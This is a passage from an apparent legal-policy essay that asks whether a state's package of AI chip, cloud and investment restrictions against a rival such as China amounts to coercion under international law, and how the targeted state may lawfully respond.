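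A powerful sender could also move from version B to version C. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force, but it has no similar article on economic pressure. The sender could use economic pressure to make the rival sign and then defend the same pressure as enforcement of the treaty.

In version D, lawyers who think coercion requires a wrongful act would disagree about whether the unlawful measure makes the rest of the package coercive. On the narrow view it does not, while Helal would count the lawful measures as coercive too because they are part of the same package. Anyone who takes either view has to explain the 1986 judgment, which found that the US embargo broke a treaty but was not intervention.

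The content of the broken treaty also matters. If the sender had promised to keep supplying computing power, it could no longer argue that the rival had no right to the supply. Breaching an unrelated tariff agreement would not help the rival in the same way.

### How severe the harm would be

For version B, and for version D under the severity threshold, the result depends on how much harm the package would do. China is the obvious test case, and its program is close behind the American one. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company about six months behind, and in July 2026 Finke used a figure of about seven. The one-month difference is too small to show that the gap is growing.

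China still depends heavily on a supply chain it does not control. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China's own emerging supply chain produces some notable AI chips.

Of these three companies, only Nvidia is American. The United States can do the most damage by stopping foreign companies from selling, but its legal position is also weakest there, because it can no longer say it is withholding only its own goods.

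Chinese reliance on American money and cloud services is harder to measure. Counts of American-backed deals and cancelled cloud contracts suggest that both have mattered. But a tribunal would most want to know what share of Chinese AI work relies on American money or rented American chips, and the counts don't show that.

Current rules still allow large training runs. A customer that rents just under the November limit of 12 million TPP gets a peak of about 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At half that speed, it could finish a run of 10^24 operations in about 15 days. The hypothetical package would be much harsher because it ends all renting.

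How long the harm lasts depends on substitutes. A company that already has chips can build a data centre quickly. The fastest large one took about four months, according to figures Finke cites from the research group Epoch AI. Factories for advanced chips take far longer. Scher and colleagues suggest that a country might need a decade or more to build AI infrastructure if the world had got rid of its existing chips and supply chain. That estimate is too pessimistic for China, which would start from a much better position. But AI chips usually remain useful for only a few years, so a long cutoff would hurt more as the old ones wore out or fell behind.

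Better software can make up for some of the missing chips. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, according to Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a company that lost half its computing power could train the model it had planned about seven and a half months late, and one that lost nine-tenths could do so about two years late. The delays would probably be longer, because researchers also need chips to test new methods.

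On this evidence, the package would probably set China back by months or a few years without ending its program. That delay would be serious for China's AI companies but hard to call severe for a state with its economy, at least compared with the embargo on Nicaragua. The same package could cripple AI work in a country with no chip industry and few investors of its own, so a lawyer who measures severity could reach the opposite conclusion there.

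The argument for cutting off a rival's AI chips can also strengthen the rival's complaint. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that access to AI chips may come to define national power, and that a country with the only superintelligence could dominate all the others. A state that believes this and imposes a cutoff can hardly call the loss of a few months a minor commercial setback. The more important AI becomes to a country's security and economy, the easier it will be to show that a cutoff is severe.

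### Why a surviving program does not settle the matter

Under the extortion model, such a package could be coercive even if China went on training leading models, though the sender would surely cite that as proof that it had coerced nobody. The test is how much harm the sender threatened or inflicted to get a decision that was not its to make. Qatar never gave in to its neighbours, and the argument for treating their pressure as coercive did not depend on whether it did.

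A program may survive because it is running on chips it bought earlier or because its government spent heavily to replace foreign money, so its survival is weak evidence about the package. The gap of about seven months also doesn't establish how close China would be without the controls it has faced since 2022. Those controls may have had almost no effect or may account for most of the gap.

Under the control model, the program's survival is better evidence for the sender, because coercion under that model depends on what the target can still do. Survival is not conclusive there either, since a program could survive on so few chips that the government no longer had any real choice about its size, and several governments accept that coercion need not remove every choice. But being unable to keep up with a competitor is different from losing control, and a program that continues to produce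 good models has probably lost little more than some speed.

### What the rival may do in return

If the package is retorsion, the rival has no legal complaint and may answer only with lawful acts. It can still, for example, refuse visas, ban investment in the sender's AI companies, and stop selling minerals to the sender unless a treaty requires the sales.

If the package is unlawful intervention, the rival can take countermeasures and demand that the sender stop and repair the damage. It could, for example, suspend a promise to protect the sender's patents, provided no special regime, such as the WTO's, excluded this. The rival would have to meet the usual conditions for countermeasures, and if a tribunal later decided the package was lawful, the rival would itself be in breach.

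Whether the package counts as intervention matters most in version B, where the rival has no other legal ground for countermeasures. In version D, the broken treaty already provides one, but classifying the package as intervention would still allow a stronger response, because proportionality takes account of how serious the wrong is and which rights it affects. In version C, a rival that trains above the limit has broken its own promise, so the sender may go beyond retorsion and take countermeasures. The rival may not answer valid countermeasures with its own.

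Since nobody knows where a court would set the threshold, a cautious rival would choose responses that are lawful whether the package counts as retorsion or as prohibited intervention. China can do this more easily than most countries because it controls minerals and a market that others need. A small state outside a training treaty might have nothing comparable to withhold, so its ability to respond at all could depend on having the right to take countermeasures.
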